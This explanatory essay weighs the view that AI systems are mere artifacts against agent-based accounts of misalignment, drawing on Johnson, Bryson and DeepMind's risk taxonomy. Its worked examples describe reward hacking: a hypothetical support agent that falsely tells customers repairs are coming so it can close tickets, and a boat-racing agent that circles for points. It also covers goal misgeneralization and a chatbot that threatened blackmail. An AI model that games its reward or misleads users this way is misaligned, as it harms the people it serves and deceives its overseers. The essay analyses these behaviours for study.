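# Does the artifact view of AI leave room for misalignment as a distinct risk?

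## What do "artifact", "agent" and "misalignment" mean here?

The artifact view of artificial intelligence (AI) is that AI systems are made things, like bridges and spreadsheets, and that their outputs count as the actions of the people who made them, never of the systems themselves. The rival agent view is that it is useful and correct to describe some trained systems as pursuing their own goals, in a functional sense of "goal" that doesn't require consciousness. The two views differ on misalignment, which occurs when a system acts against what its developer or user intended, with no ill-intentioned user behind it. On the artifact view, misalignment looks like another kind of engineering mistake, but many alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems do what people intend, regard it as a distinct risk.

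### How developers make a model

Ordinary software follows instructions that a programmer wrote. A modern AI model is a neural network, a very large arrangement of simple calculating units joined by connections. Each connection has a strength, called a weight or parameter. Developers choose the data, an objective (a score for how good an output is) and a training procedure, but the procedure sets the weights by repeatedly adjusting them in whatever direction improves the score. The resulting weights produce the model's behavior.

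The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, describes this as happening in stages. During pre-training, developers run the model over billions or trillions of examples of text, images or audio. This takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. A language model repeatedly predicts the next piece of a text, and each poor prediction leads to a small change in the weights. The result is a base model, which contains a great deal of information but is not specialized for any particular task.

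Post-training adapts the base model to a particular use. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model further on examples from the relevant field, such as radiological images. In reinforcement learning, they give the model's outputs a score, called the "reward", and adjust the weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The score can come from human judges or from an automatic check, such as whether a piece of mathematics is correct. Finally, developers add software that provides a chat window, filters content, or gives the model access to the web or a company's databases. Some of this software lets the model carry out a plan over many steps. The industry calls the result an "AI agent", meaning a system that can act in the world with limited human oversight.

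Humans make every choice in this process, but few of those choices directly settle what the model will do in a given situation. Engineers can inspect every weight and still be unable to tell how the model will respond to a case that was not in its training data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that developers cannot fully predict or control which behaviors a model will show. Defenders of the artifact view emphasize the human choices, while defenders of the agent view emphasize the gap between those choices and the model's behavior.

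### The two views in brief

In *Computer systems*, the philosopher Deborah Johnson (2006) uses "artifact" to mean a product of human contrivance, which includes computers as well as toasters and automobiles. She expected computer systems to behave ever more independently, but held that however independent they became, they would remain the direct or indirect products of human behavior, institutions and decisions. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson (2026) applies the same idea to current systems in *The Limits of Artificial Agency*, writing that deep learning is "also engineered" and that AI is "a corporate output". In *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise*, Rehak (2025) attributes the outcomes of all AI systems primarily to design decisions, in which Rehak includes random factors and errors. Unlike Johnson, Rehak limits this claim to the time before artificial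 general intelligence, meaning systems truly capable of autonomous learning and abstract thought.

In its strongest form, the artifact view holds that only people and their organizations can answer for what an AI system does, because people decide to build it, choose what it learns from, decide what counts as success, test it, sell it and can withdraw it. On this view, saying "the AI did it" misreports who did it. The view still allows that AI can be dangerous. In *Just an Artifact*, Bryson and Kime (2011) locate the danger in misuse, "either through carelessness or malevolence, by the people who control them". They don't list misalignment as a separate cause, so either it is a form of carelessness or the list is incomplete.

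Stating the agent view requires care because the word "agent" has a very wide range of meanings. According to Bryson, the computer scientist Pattie Maes argued decades ago for applying it to both animals and "animats", their artificial counterparts, so that researchers could discuss natural and artificial intelligence together. Bryson defines an agent as any vector of change, including a chemical agent, and a moral agent as one that a society holds responsible for its actions. Nobody disputes that AI systems are agents in the first sense, and the agent view does not require that anyone hold them responsible. It requires something closer to the "intentional agent" that List (2025) describes in *Can AI systems have free will?*, which is an entity capable of goal-directed action on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.

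List, building on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, proposes that we judge whether a machine is such an entity by asking whether we have good explanatory reasons to view it as one. Dennett called this way of explaining a system the intentional stance, and it doesn't require evidence of an inner life. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a thermostat, which "will switch on the heating once it finds the room too cold". That description is a workable model of the thermostat, but we could do without it, because a wiring diagram predicts just as much. Nobody has a usable equivalent for a network with billions of weights, so a description in terms of goals may be the best predictor available.

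A learned goal, in this functional sense, is an outcome that a trained system reliably steers toward even when circumstances change, whether or not anyone specified it. The test is to change the circumstances. If the system then reaches the same outcome by different means, describing it as having that goal has some explanatory value. The agent view at its strongest is that some trained systems pass this test, and that they still pass it even though people built them. List admits that many people will think Dennett's criterion makes agency depend too much on the observer, so defenders of the agent view have to show that its descriptions are correct as well as convenient.

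Neither position needs a claim about consciousness. Bryson and Kime regard consciousness as a bundle of phenomena with no single agreed definition, and they make their case without defining it. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) reserves moral agency for humans on other grounds, arguing that if the purpose of accountability is to maintain or improve a society, only humans should be held to account. Some writers do require more, and Rehak lists a moment of conscious decision among the marks of agency, but the artifact view does not depend on that requirement. On the other side, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that current systems have capacities that support "as-if" descriptions involving goals and memory, and treats consciousness as a separate question. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise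 defines "deception" as behavior that systematically produces false beliefs in others, with no assumption about what, if anything, the system experiences.

### Misalignment, misuse and accident

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish misalignment from misuse and accidents most simply, in an essay on AI as "normal technology" for the Knight First Amendment Institute. In misuse, a person deliberately uses the system to do harm, as when a fraudster has a model write a phishing email. In an accident, in the ordinary sense, something breaks or somebody mishandles it, such as when a server fails halfway through a payment or a technician connects the system to the wrong database. In misalignment, the system works as designed or commanded and nobody means harm, but the design or command did not match what the developer or user intended, because it is hard to specify an objective completely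 and correctly. Their example is a program for a boat-racing game that learned to circle one area indefinitely, hitting the same targets for points, instead of heading for the finish line.

Narayanan and Kapoor see AI as a tool and reject the idea of AI as an agent in determining its own future. They still discuss misalignment under its own heading, so using the word does not commit anyone to the agent view.

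The distinction between misuse and misalignment matters in practice because measures against one can make the other worse. A system that does exactly what its user wants is aligned with that user, which makes it more useful if the user is a criminal. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse for this reason, although techniques that do not are possible in principle.

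In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind draw the boundaries differently, sorting risks partly by which actor, if any, has bad intent. They call harm misalignment only if the AI system *knowingly* causes it against the developer's intent. If the system doesn't know, they call it a mistake. For example, an AI agent that runs a power grid might overload a transmission line because it has no information that the line needs maintenance. They use "knowing" broadly, to include even an "instinctive" bias that the model has learned. Another group, structural risks, covers harms that arise among many people, organizations and systems with no single one at fault. They warn that the groups overlap. They sort risks this way because different groups need different remedies. They expect standard safety engineering, such as testing, to drastically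 reduce the risk from mistakes, but for misalignment they want developers to add defenses that treat the model as an untrusted insider.

*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema et al., 2026) uses a narrower notion still, in which misalignment risk is the concern that an AI will pursue a goal other than the one its creators intended to instill, with superhuman competence. The paper contrasts this with failures that resemble industrial accidents, in which the system behaves unpredictably and pursues no consistent goal.

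The *International AI Safety Report 2026* classifies misalignment under "malfunctions", alongside ordinary unreliability, as a defender of the artifact view would. It gives two definitions of misalignment, one based on *goals* that conflict with the intentions of developers, users or society, and the other on a propensity for *behaviors* that conflict with those intentions. A defender of the artifact view could accept the definition based on behaviors but would have to reject the one based on goals. The report's example is a chatbot that threatened a user with blackmail, which counts as misaligned simply because it produced outputs that no one intended. By that standard, nearly every unwanted output would count as misalignment.

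Misalignment can be defined as a system acting against what its developer or user intended, with no ill-intentioned user behind it. This definition refers to people's intentions because one that mentioned the system's goals would assume what the artifact view denies. It also excludes ordinary breakdowns and mishandling, because if misalignment covered every unwanted output, there would be nothing left for it to be distinct from.

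### A support agent that closes tickets

In a hypothetical example, a company that sells household appliances online wants an AI system to handle complaints. Each complaint opens a ticket. The system can read order records, issue refunds, arrange repairs, write to the customer and mark the ticket as closed. The company wants customers' problems solved, but a computer can count closed tickets more easily than it can tell whether a problem was solved. So the engineers train the system by reinforcement learning and give it one point for each ticket it closes.

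Suppose that a real solution takes ten steps and closes the ticket four times out of five, while a polite message followed by the command to close takes two steps and always closes it. At one point per closed ticket, a hundred steps earn eight points with real solutions and fifty with polite messages. The training procedure strengthens whatever earns more, so after enough rounds the system tells a customer with a broken washing machine that the matter is in hand and closes the ticket, although no engineer or customer told it to do this. Researchers call this specification gaming, or reward hacking, because the system satisfies the objective as written but defeats its purpose.

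One can describe this as a badly designed product. The company wanted solved problems, but its engineers chose to reward closed tickets. Its testers counted those tickets without calling any customers, and its managers approved the release. On this description, the false assurances to customers are the company's own. The remedy is to reward something closer to a solved problem, check the results and compensate the people whose washing machines are still broken.

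One can also describe it as a system pursuing the wrong goal. On this description, training has produced a system that steers toward closed tickets and solves customers' problems only when that helps to close one. This also implies a prediction about what the system would do in new conditions. Suppose the company forbids it to close any ticket within a day of the customer's last message. If closed tickets are a learned goal, we should expect the system to find other ways to close them, perhaps by sending messages that discourage customers from writing back. If training has only produced a habit of sending one message and issuing one command, the new rule will block the habit. The events described so far are compatible with both. The company's figures wouldn't settle the question either, because a system with the wrong objective can look perfectly competent. *A Behavioural and Representational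 Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) raises this danger about capable systems in general.

The definitions also differ on this case. It is clearly misalignment under the definition based on intent. Under Shah and colleagues' definition, it is presumably misalignment if the system has just retrieved a record that shows no repair order and still writes that a technician is on the way, but a mistake if the system has misread the record. Hägele and colleagues would not count it as a misalignment risk, because nothing about the system is superhuman, though its errors are too consistent to resemble an industrial accident.

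An engineer might say that the company built a bad product, and an alignment researcher might say that the system is pursuing the wrong goal. Both descriptions fit the events, and both trace the trouble to a reward that people chose. The two descriptions may refer to the same risk, in which case whatever finds and corrects bad designs will also deal with wrong goals. Or the researcher may be describing a further risk, that the system will keep producing the unwanted outcome by new means after its makers have repaired the fault they found.

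## Why do some scholars say an AI's outputs are its makers' actions?

Defenders of the artifact view hold that when the support agent in the appliance example writes that a technician is on the way, the company has misled the customer. They often justify this with a short phrase like "AI is a product" or "humans are responsible". Such phrases can express three separate claims, and each needs its own argument.

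The responsibility claim is that makers must answer for their system's outputs. If so, the company owes the customer a repair and perhaps compensation. The authorship claim is that the outputs are the makers' own acts. If so, the company itself gave the false assurance. The explanation claim is that the makers' choices fully explain the system's behavior. If so, someone who knew everything about how the company chose the reward, the data and the tests would understand why the system sent that message rather than another.

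A person can hold one of these claims without the others. In many countries, a dog's owner must pay if the dog bites someone, even though the bite is not the owner's action. A company that prints a false advertisement has made a false statement even if a freelance copywriter chose the words, so the company is the author although its own choices don't fully explain the text. Strictly speaking, the artifact view is the authorship claim, but many arguments for it support one of the other two.

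### Why makers must answer for outputs

Bryson (2020), in *The Artificial Intelligence of the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, starts from the word "artificial", which means that people made the thing. She takes this to mean that people are responsible for it by default. Responsibility, she writes, "is not a fact of nature", and nothing in biology or computer science determines where human responsibility must end. People invented the practice of holding one another responsible, and they can decide how to apply it to new things. Bryson thinks they should apply it in whatever way keeps enough social order for people to live with dignity.

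In a 2026 talk at AAMAS, a research conference on autonomous agents, Bryson defined responsibility as what the moral agents of a society assign to one another to uphold that society. This implies that they are peers, and in her view robots are not. She sorted candidates by whether they can know and carry out the law, and by whether they are unique and vulnerable. Most humans and many corporations meet both tests. She placed "intelligent law systems" beside shell companies, which can follow the law but are not both unique and vulnerable. Her advice was to follow the money and "dissuade those guys". An AI system is hard to dissuade because its owners can copy it and restore it from a backup, a difference from people that Bryson and Kime had already pointed out.

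Johnson and Verdicchio (2018), in *AI, agency and responsibility*, give much the same reason for restricting responsibility to humans. They regard responsibility as a way to motivate people to behave well, so they want it to rest with whoever can make bad outcomes less likely, and they argue that placing it on the software would "do no good".

Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Margaret Mitchell and Angelina McMillan-Major reached a similar conclusion. Their 2021 paper "Stochastic Parrots" had described language models as systems that stitch together likely sequences of words without reference to meaning. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter calling for a pause in AI development. The four replied on March 31, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*. They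 objected to language that humanizes automated systems because, they said, it leads people to trust the outputs uncritically and to credit the machine with agency.

Their remedy is a version of the responsibility claim. *Ethicists fire back at 'AI Pause' letter* quotes a call for builders to be "made accountable for the outputs produced" and for organizations to disclose their training data and model architectures. The summary of *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, on the website of DAIR, the research institute that Gebru founded, comes closer to a claim of authorship. It traces harms to "the acts of people and corporations deploying automated systems", but the act it describes is deploying the system, and it does not call each output an act.

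None of these arguments depends on what happens inside the system. The responsibility claim is therefore hard to refute, since evidence that a model pursues a learned goal would not weaken the reasons for holding its makers responsible. But it also can't be used to choose between the artifact view and the agent view. Someone who holds the agent view can accept the claim in full, just as a dog's owner can accept liability for a bite and still believe that dogs want things.

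### Whether outputs are the makers' acts

The claim that an AI's outputs are its makers' actions depends on a theory of action. Johnson uses what she describes as the standard account in philosophy, on which behavior counts as an action if it meets five conditions. First, the agent has an internal state that includes beliefs, desires and an "intending to act". Second, something happens outwardly, such as a movement of the body. Third, the internal state causes that event. Fourth, the event has an effect. Fifth, the effect falls on someone whom it can help or harm. Johnson grants that computers plausibly meet the last four. For example, a program's internal states can cause a signal that switches off a patient's life support.

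Johnson denies that computers meet the condition about internal states. In her example, two men, John and Jack, have the same beliefs and desires about a woman named Mary, and each has a gun at hand. John picks his up and shoots, and Jack does not. The difference is that John formed an intending to act, which Johnson says came from his freedom. Some researchers had suggested that neural networks are also non-deterministic, meaning that nothing fixes their behavior in advance, and so might be free in a comparable way. Johnson answered that we cannot know whether the two kinds of indeterminacy are alike in the respect that matters morally. This answer is weak because it implies only that nobody has shown computers to be moral agents, while Johnson concludes that they can never be independent ones.

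Johnson also describes what artifacts add to human action. Designers make an artifact "poised to behave" in certain ways when it receives certain input. A search engine is poised to return results when someone types a query, although its programmers never listed the results for every query. Johnson calls this the artifact's intentionality, which she says comes from the people who design and use it. A landmine can kill a child many years after soldiers laid it. Neither the soldiers nor the designers meant to kill that child, but their intentions explain why the mine was there and why it exploded. Johnson concludes that designer, artifact and user act together.

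Johnson writes that a program is "part of an action but it is not alone an actor". So, as the artifact view holds, an AI's outputs are never its own acts. But they are only partly its makers' acts, because the user and the artifact also contribute to them.

Johnson and Mario Verdicchio later developed this argument using the Volkswagen emissions fraud. They distinguish *causal agency*, the power to bring something about, from *intentional agency*, the capacity to act on intentions. Even an alarm clock has causal agency, but they reserve intentional agency for people. They call it *triadic agency* when people act with technology. A user gives a designer a goal, the designer makes an artifact to achieve it, and the artifact supplies causal power. At Volkswagen, the users were the managers, who wanted diesel cars that would meet both American emissions rules and certain performance targets.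 The engineers installed software that detected emissions tests and switched on the emissions controls only during them. In normal driving, emissions rose to as much as 40 times the legal limit. The software was essential to the fraud, but Johnson and Verdicchio knew of nobody who had held it responsible.

Johnson and Verdicchio then imagine that Volkswagen, instead of using engineers to write the software, gives an advanced AI the goal of passing the test without making the car more expensive, and the AI produces the same cheating software. (This was futuristic in 2018, but AI systems now routinely write software.) They count the AI as part of the agency that produced the fraud, but only as a cause. They say it can't be malicious or negligent, because both require intentions. To find out who is responsible, they look to the people who commissioned and built the AI and ask what those people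 thought about illegal solutions. The managers might be at fault if they asked for a system that would solve problems regardless of the law, and the engineers might be negligent if they never asked whether the system would have to meet legal requirements.

In this account, people and artifacts share agency, but only people bear responsibility. This firmly supports the claim that makers are responsible for an AI's outputs, but it counts against the claim that they authored those outputs in the strict sense, because nobody at the imagined Volkswagen chose to cheat. The managers set a goal and failed to limit how a machine might reach it, and it would be a stretch to say they designed the cheating software.

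The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* reports the philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek's view that technologies are "active mediators" that help shape what people perceive and do, as a search engine does when it ranks results. According to the entry, this shared agency challenges conventional notions of responsibility that ignore technology's active role. Johnson accepts that role but takes it as a reason to look more closely at designers.

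Much of the argument depends on the premise that software has no intentions. Johnson and Verdicchio support this premise by saying that AI is computational and intentions are not. They admit they have no decisive evidence against computationalism, the theory that mental states could be computations, but add that their opponents cannot show that AI could have intentions like ours. Anyone who defines intentions functionally, as List does with beliefs and desires, will reject the premise. Tracing responsibility back to people doesn't require the premise, because people decided to build the system and give it a task whichever theory of mind is correct.

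Bryson and Kime make the most direct statement of authorship, writing about computer-generated art and music that the "creators are those who design and/or operate the AI". In an interview for Carnegie Council's *Is AI Just an Artifact?* (2024), Bryson similarly called AI "an extension of corporate intelligence". Bryson and Kime suggest treating designers and operators as the creators because they think this would disrupt existing ethics less than treating the AI as one. That is a reason to adopt a convention, but it doesn't show that the convention describes how the outputs came about.

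They also try to explain why people find the suggestion hard to accept. Humans have long defined themselves by what separates them from other animals, chiefly language and reasoning. A machine that uses language therefore looks like one of us, and we assume it wants what we want. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, could beat most people at chess, but its program contained no representation of power or human society.

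Yet Bryson and Kime describe a case that is hard to fit with the idea of authorship. Internet worms, programs that copy themselves from machine to machine, can disable computers by taking up all their processing time, even if neither the programmer nor the program intends it. The creator of a famous worm in 1988 wanted copies running on as many machines as possible. Releasing the worm was clearly an act, and the disabled computers were a result of that act, as a broken fence is the result of careless parking. Whether we say that the creator disabled them is partly a matter of convention.

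### Whether makers' choices explain the behavior

Johnson and Verdicchio (2017), in *Reframing AI Discourse*, come closest to the explanation claim. They distinguish two things that people call "AI". A computational artifact is a program, together with any sensors and moving parts. An AI system, in their usage, is that artifact plus the people and institutions that make it useful. A program may select a drone's targets, but people decide when to launch the drone and what instructions to give it, and its strike counts as an act of war only because governments treat it as one. People who look only at the artifact overlook the decisions of funders, designers and operators, so the artifact seems to have become what it is without human help. Johnson and Verdicchio call this "sociotechnical blindness".

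Johnson and Verdicchio also think that the artifact by itself is less mysterious than it looks. They call an artifact autonomous when it selects its course of action while running, in response to its surroundings and without human intervention. Suppose a trading program finds two equally good companies. Its designers can make it ask the user which shares to buy or pick at random. The random choice makes the program more autonomous and harder to predict, but the designers chose that method. Observers usually fail to predict such a program because they lack information, such as the state of the market or the exact millisecond when the random number generator started.

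Designers also limit what an artifact can do by choosing its sensors and moving parts. People can't predict exactly where a Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, will turn next, but they know it won't fly. Johnson and Verdicchio say the same is true of machines that learn. They cite a Microsoft chatbot that picked up racial slurs from Twitter users and repeated them. The content of its tweets was surprising, but the bot did not learn to do anything other than tweet, and its designers might have caught the problem with better testing. As for goals, they say we can always trace whatever drives an artifact back to a human designer's choice, even if one machine designed another along the way.

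These arguments establish the limits on what an AI can do and the origins of its behavior, but they don't fully explain that behavior. The limits were informative about a chatbot that could only tweet, but they are much less informative about a present-day AI agent with a web browser, which can reach a bank's website without learning any new kind of action. As for origins, if a customer asks why the support agent promised a technician, "because the company trained it that way" is true, but it would be just as true of any other message the system might have sent. Johnson and Verdicchio allow that an instruction can enter a robot's memory "indirectly by means of machine learning", but they say little about how much the designers' choices explain when it does.

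Bryson addresses machine learning more directly, arguing that a system is still designed when its makers automate part of the design. People choose the learning algorithm, the data, the standard for releasing the system, and whether to keep testing it afterwards. In the 2026 talk, Bryson extended the point to the networks behind current language models, which she described as products of mathematics, systems engineering, graphics chips and smartphone data. But in a diagram of such a model, she labeled only the guardrails, the added training that suppresses unwanted outputs, as "Designed and Trained". She labeled the foundation model beneath them "Derived From Human Culture". The makers decided to train on what people say on the internet, but they did not decide what those people said, so even in Bryson's account the makers' choices only partly explain the model's outputs.

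Bryson's case for holding developers responsible doesn't require knowing how a system's weights produce its outputs. Auditors check a company's records to see whether its staff followed proper procedures, without examining how the employees' brains work. Bryson thinks AI developers can meet the same standard by logging how they built, trained and tested a system. Outsiders can also treat the finished system as a black box, varying the inputs to see how the outputs change. In the appliance example, an auditor could discover from the records that nobody had ever called a customer to check on a closed ticket. That would be enough to hold the company responsible, even if the auditor didn't know how the weights produced any particular message.

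### When the makers are surprised

AI systems often surprise their makers, and it can seem unfair to blame people for what they didn't expect. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that learning machines create a "responsibility gap", in which nobody can justly be held responsible for what a machine has done. Johnson and Verdicchio discuss his example of AIBO, a robot dog that learns by experiment that galloping saves battery power, gallops around an apartment and injures a small child. Matthias calls this unforeseeable. Ordinary morality gives him some support, and Johnson herself writes that we don't hold people responsible for consequences they could not foresee.

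Johnson and Verdicchio reply that the designers gave the robot both the goal of saving power and the ability to gallop, so they should also have given it the goal of avoiding obstacles. This answers the example well, because the designers could easily have foreseen that a running robot might hit a child. It works less well for kinds of harm that nobody had thought of.

Johnson replies more generally with the example of a program that searches the internet for vulnerable computers, plants a worm in each one and learns which techniques work best. Over time, neither its designer nor its user can know precisely how it does this. Their ignorance "makes no difference", Johnson writes, because it means only that they are "engaging in risky behavior". This seems to conflict with her remark about unforeseeable consequences, but the two are compatible if we separate the particular output from the general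 risk. Although the makers could not foresee what the program would do in each case, they could foresee that it would act in ways they had not expected, and they released it anyway.

The example makes this reply look easier than it is, because anyone who sends out a program to infect other people's computers already means harm. The case is harder when a company tests its product thoroughly, restricts what it can do and still gets a harmful surprise. It would be unfair to call that company reckless. Johnson and Verdicchio allow for several kinds of responsibility, including negligence, which they think would apply to people who delegate goals to an AI without setting adequate boundaries. They also mention strict liability, under which a maker pays for harm regardless of fault. This fits their account of what responsibility is for, since a company that knows it will have to pay for surprises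 has a reason to look for them before release, and to hold the product back if it can't rule out the worst ones.

Surprising outputs are a bigger problem for the explanation claim. Johnson and Verdicchio attribute unpredictability to missing information, such as an input or a random number. But engineers can have all of that information about a large neural network and still be unable to explain its output. The responsibility claim can hold without an explanation, but then it doesn't establish whether the surprising output was an engineering mistake, because a maker can owe compensation for a fault that nobody yet knew how to prevent.

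## If outputs are the makers' actions, is misalignment only design error?

A defender of the artifact view can try to get from the authorship claim to a conclusion about misalignment in four steps:

1. An AI system's outputs are its makers' acts.
2. An unwanted output is therefore a failure by the makers.
3. A failure by makers in building a system is a design error.
4. Misalignment consists of unwanted outputs, so misalignment is design error.

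If this argument is sound, misalignment doesn't need its own science. Companies could prevent it the way they prevent faulty brakes, by hiring competent engineers, testing the product and compensating anyone it hurts.

### Testing the steps

The first step is the authorship claim, which Johnson's account supports only in part. But suppose it is true.

The second step depends on an ambiguity in the word "failure", which can mean either getting an unwanted result or doing something one should have done differently. If a surgeon operates correctly and the patient still dies, the operation was the surgeon's act and it failed in the first sense, but the surgeon made no error. Knowing whose act something was therefore doesn't settle whether that person acted badly.

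Legal analysis of AI shows the same gap. *Operational Agency* (2026) discusses a driverless Cruise car that detected a severe collision and then tried to pull over instead of stopping where it was. The paper shifts attention from the car's "choice" to the developer's design choices, much as the first step does. But it needs further evidence to show that the design was defective. It points out that two other developers, Waymo and Mobileye, had publicly documented plans for their cars to stop safely after a collision, so a safer design was feasible.

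Some unwanted outputs don't result from how anyone built the system. In their 2025 report for Google DeepMind, Shah and colleagues imagine an AI that makes a normally funny joke about death to a user at a funeral. Nobody had told the system about the funeral. They call this an *extrinsic* reason for harm because it lies in the surroundings. An *intrinsic* reason lies in the system or its training, so the system could in principle predict it. They count harm as misalignment only when it has intrinsic reasons that the designers would not endorse. The second step therefore needs to cover only outputs that result from how the makers built the system.

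The word "design" in the third step is too narrow, though the word "error" causes more trouble. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) explains that product liability law separates manufacturing defects from design defects. A product has a manufacturing defect when its maker departed from the normal production process, as when one batch of bottles cools too quickly and cracks. A design defect is a feature that brings more risk than benefit, and it affects every unit. A defender of the argument can avoid this problem by using "design" to cover production as well.

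### Wide and narrow design error

"Design error" can mean any unwanted behavior that results from how people made a system or, more narrowly, an identifiable mistake that competent makers could have avoided with the knowledge available.

*The Reasonable Person Standard for AI* (2024) describes two tests courts use for design defects, which roughly match these senses. Under the consumer expectations test, a product is defective if it doesn't behave as people can reasonably expect, even if nobody can identify what its makers did wrong. Under the other test, it is defective if the makers passed over a reasonable alternative design. An injured person usually has to show that the alternative was available, safer and economically practical, which means naming something the makers should have done.

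The conclusion of the four-step argument is true in the wide sense. The definition of misalignment already excludes ill-intentioned users and ordinary breakdowns, so what remains comes mostly from the objective, the data and the training. (A user's badly worded command may be an exception, although the makers also influenced how literally the system takes commands.) But this conclusion doesn't depend on the authorship claim, because people who hold the agent view also believe that a system's learned goals came from training that people set up. Both sides accept the wide conclusion, so it gives no reason to prefer one view over the other.

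In the wide sense, "design error" also gives engineers very little to work with. It covers every unwanted result of the building process, so no investigation of such a result could ever clear the makers. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, makes a similar complaint about "misalignment". If people infer misalignment from bad outcomes, Großmann writes, it risks becoming a "catch-all explanation for failure" that nobody can test. Großmann imagines an AI system that invented the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, in 2000. The system would have been aligned by the intentions and knowledge of the time. If transformers later contributed to severe harm, people judging by outcomes would relabel it as misaligned.

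*The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents* (2026) examines 482 instances of tasks that AI systems performed in connection with workplace incidents. It classes a system as misaligned if it showed different traits from those workers would have preferred. It then assesses whether the incident would still have occurred if the system had shown the opposite trait, for example if it had been practical instead of imaginative. Such a broad category can show a company which trait to change, but not whether the excess of imagination came from the data, the reward or a wrong setting, each of which has a different remedy.

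People who start with a broad category of failure often have to divide it. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) counts misalignment as a kind of malfunction, but separates it from "pure malfunction", in which a system stops working as intended for other reasons. Its example is a fault in the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3, which gave bizarre responses to prompts containing certain strings of characters. One reason for the distinction is that scientists could solve misalignment and still face unpredictable pure malfunctions.

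In the narrow sense, the claim that "misalignment is design error" is worth disputing because it implies that enough care with existing methods would prevent every case. A single case that competent makers could not have prevented would refute it. The four-step argument does not support this claim, because its first two steps concern whose acts the outputs are, which has no bearing on what the makers could have known. The argument is convincing only to someone who reads "design error" in the wide sense at the third step and in the narrow sense at the fourth.

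### A coding slip and a wrong objective

The narrow claim fits some cases very well. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes a training run in which researchers used human ratings to reward a language model for writing text people wanted. While reorganizing their code, they introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward, so that the worst-rated text earned the most. This alone would usually have produced incoherent text, but the bug also reversed the sign of a penalty that normally keeps the model close to natural language. As a result, the model learned to write fluent text that raters would score poorly. Because the researchers had told the raters to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, the model soon wrote nothing else, even when the opening it had to continue was innocent.

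The researchers were asleep and noticed the problem only when training had finished. They suggested letting any rater stop a training run that was going wrong, much as workers in Toyota's factories can pull a cord to stop the production line. This was a design error in both senses, since the researchers could point to the faulty change in the code and a simple check could have caught it. Yet the model behaved systematically enough to be described as pursuing bad ratings. So a narrow design error can produce behavior that looks goal-directed, and finding the error doesn't show that it's wrong to describe the behavior in terms of a goal.

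The boat-racing agent is a less clear case. According to OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), most people take the aim of the game CoastRunners to be finishing the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. The game awards points for hitting targets along the route but does not directly reward progress around the course. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect success in the race, and trained an agent by reinforcement learning to maximize it. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could circle and hit three targets, timing its movements to reach them as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

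DeepMind (2020) describes the points for targets as a *shaping reward*, an extra reward that developers give along the way because a single reward at the end is hard to learn from. Such rewards can change which behavior earns the most, unless they are "potential-based". In the simplest version, developers assign each position *s* on the course a number Φ(*s*), which is higher for positions closer to the finish. A move from *s* to *t* then earns Φ(*t*) − Φ(*s*). If the boat goes in a circle through positions *a*, *b* and *c*, it earns

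[Φ(*b*) − Φ(*a*)] + [Φ(*c*) − Φ(*b*)] + [Φ(*a*) − Φ(*c*)] = 0.

Circling earns the boat nothing under this scheme, because it loses on the way back whatever it gained on the way out. But if targets reappeared and each were worth ten points, a boat circling through three of them would gain 30 points per lap for as long as the game lasted.

The boat case is clearly a design error in the wide sense, and probably also in the narrow sense. The makers wrongly assumed that a high score meant a good race, and anyone who watched the boat for a minute could have seen that it didn't. OpenAI thought that a very small amount of human feedback might have prevented the circling. But it also wrote that it is often "difficult or infeasible" to capture exactly what people want an agent to do, and that the remedies could have faults of their own. For example, an agent that learned from many racing games in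 which leaving the road carries only a small penalty might treat leaving the road as unimportant where it matters a great deal. A wrong objective is a narrow design error if the makers could have found a better one. They could have for a boat race, but even experts may not know how to write a complete objective for a task like giving good advice.

### A correct objective and an undiscoverable fault

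Training can also go wrong when the objective is right. In goal misgeneralization, a system learns a goal that works in training but differs from the intended goal in new situations. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) gives several examples, including an agent that learned to follow its partner although its reward depended only on visiting colored spheres in the right order. The paper's definition doesn't require a "desire" or any internal representation of a goal, so a defender of the artifact view can accept that goal misgeneralization happens.

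Suppose that on its second attempt, the appliance company has staff call every customer during training, and the system earns a point only if the appliance works again. Suppose also that the customers in the training data wrote a thank-you message whenever their problem was solved, and never otherwise. A system that steers toward working appliances and one that steers toward thank-you messages would earn the same points, so training could produce either. After release, the service reaches customers who thank anyone who answers them. The system that steers toward thanks stops work as soon as it gets them, leaving these customers' appliances broken.

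This is a design error in the wide sense, because the company's training produced the behavior. It is also one in the narrow sense if competent makers could have known which customers were missing from the training data. In a simple game that Shah, Varma and colleagues studied, more varied training corrected the fault. A defender of the narrow claim can say that the appliance company should also have used more varied data, and that may be fair here, since a polite customer is easy to imagine. But training data can't cover every difference among the general public, so engineers need to know which differences matter before they have seen the failure.

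Testing helps, but it can't close this gap completely. Großmann cites a proof that it is impossible, in general, to certify from a finite number of observations that a system meets an alignment requirement across an unlimited range of inputs. Großmann acknowledges that such results concern the worst case, and that engineers may be able to check a restricted system for a narrow task. The proof therefore doesn't show that any particular failure was unavoidable, but it does count against the assumption that competent makers could always have ensured safety through testing.

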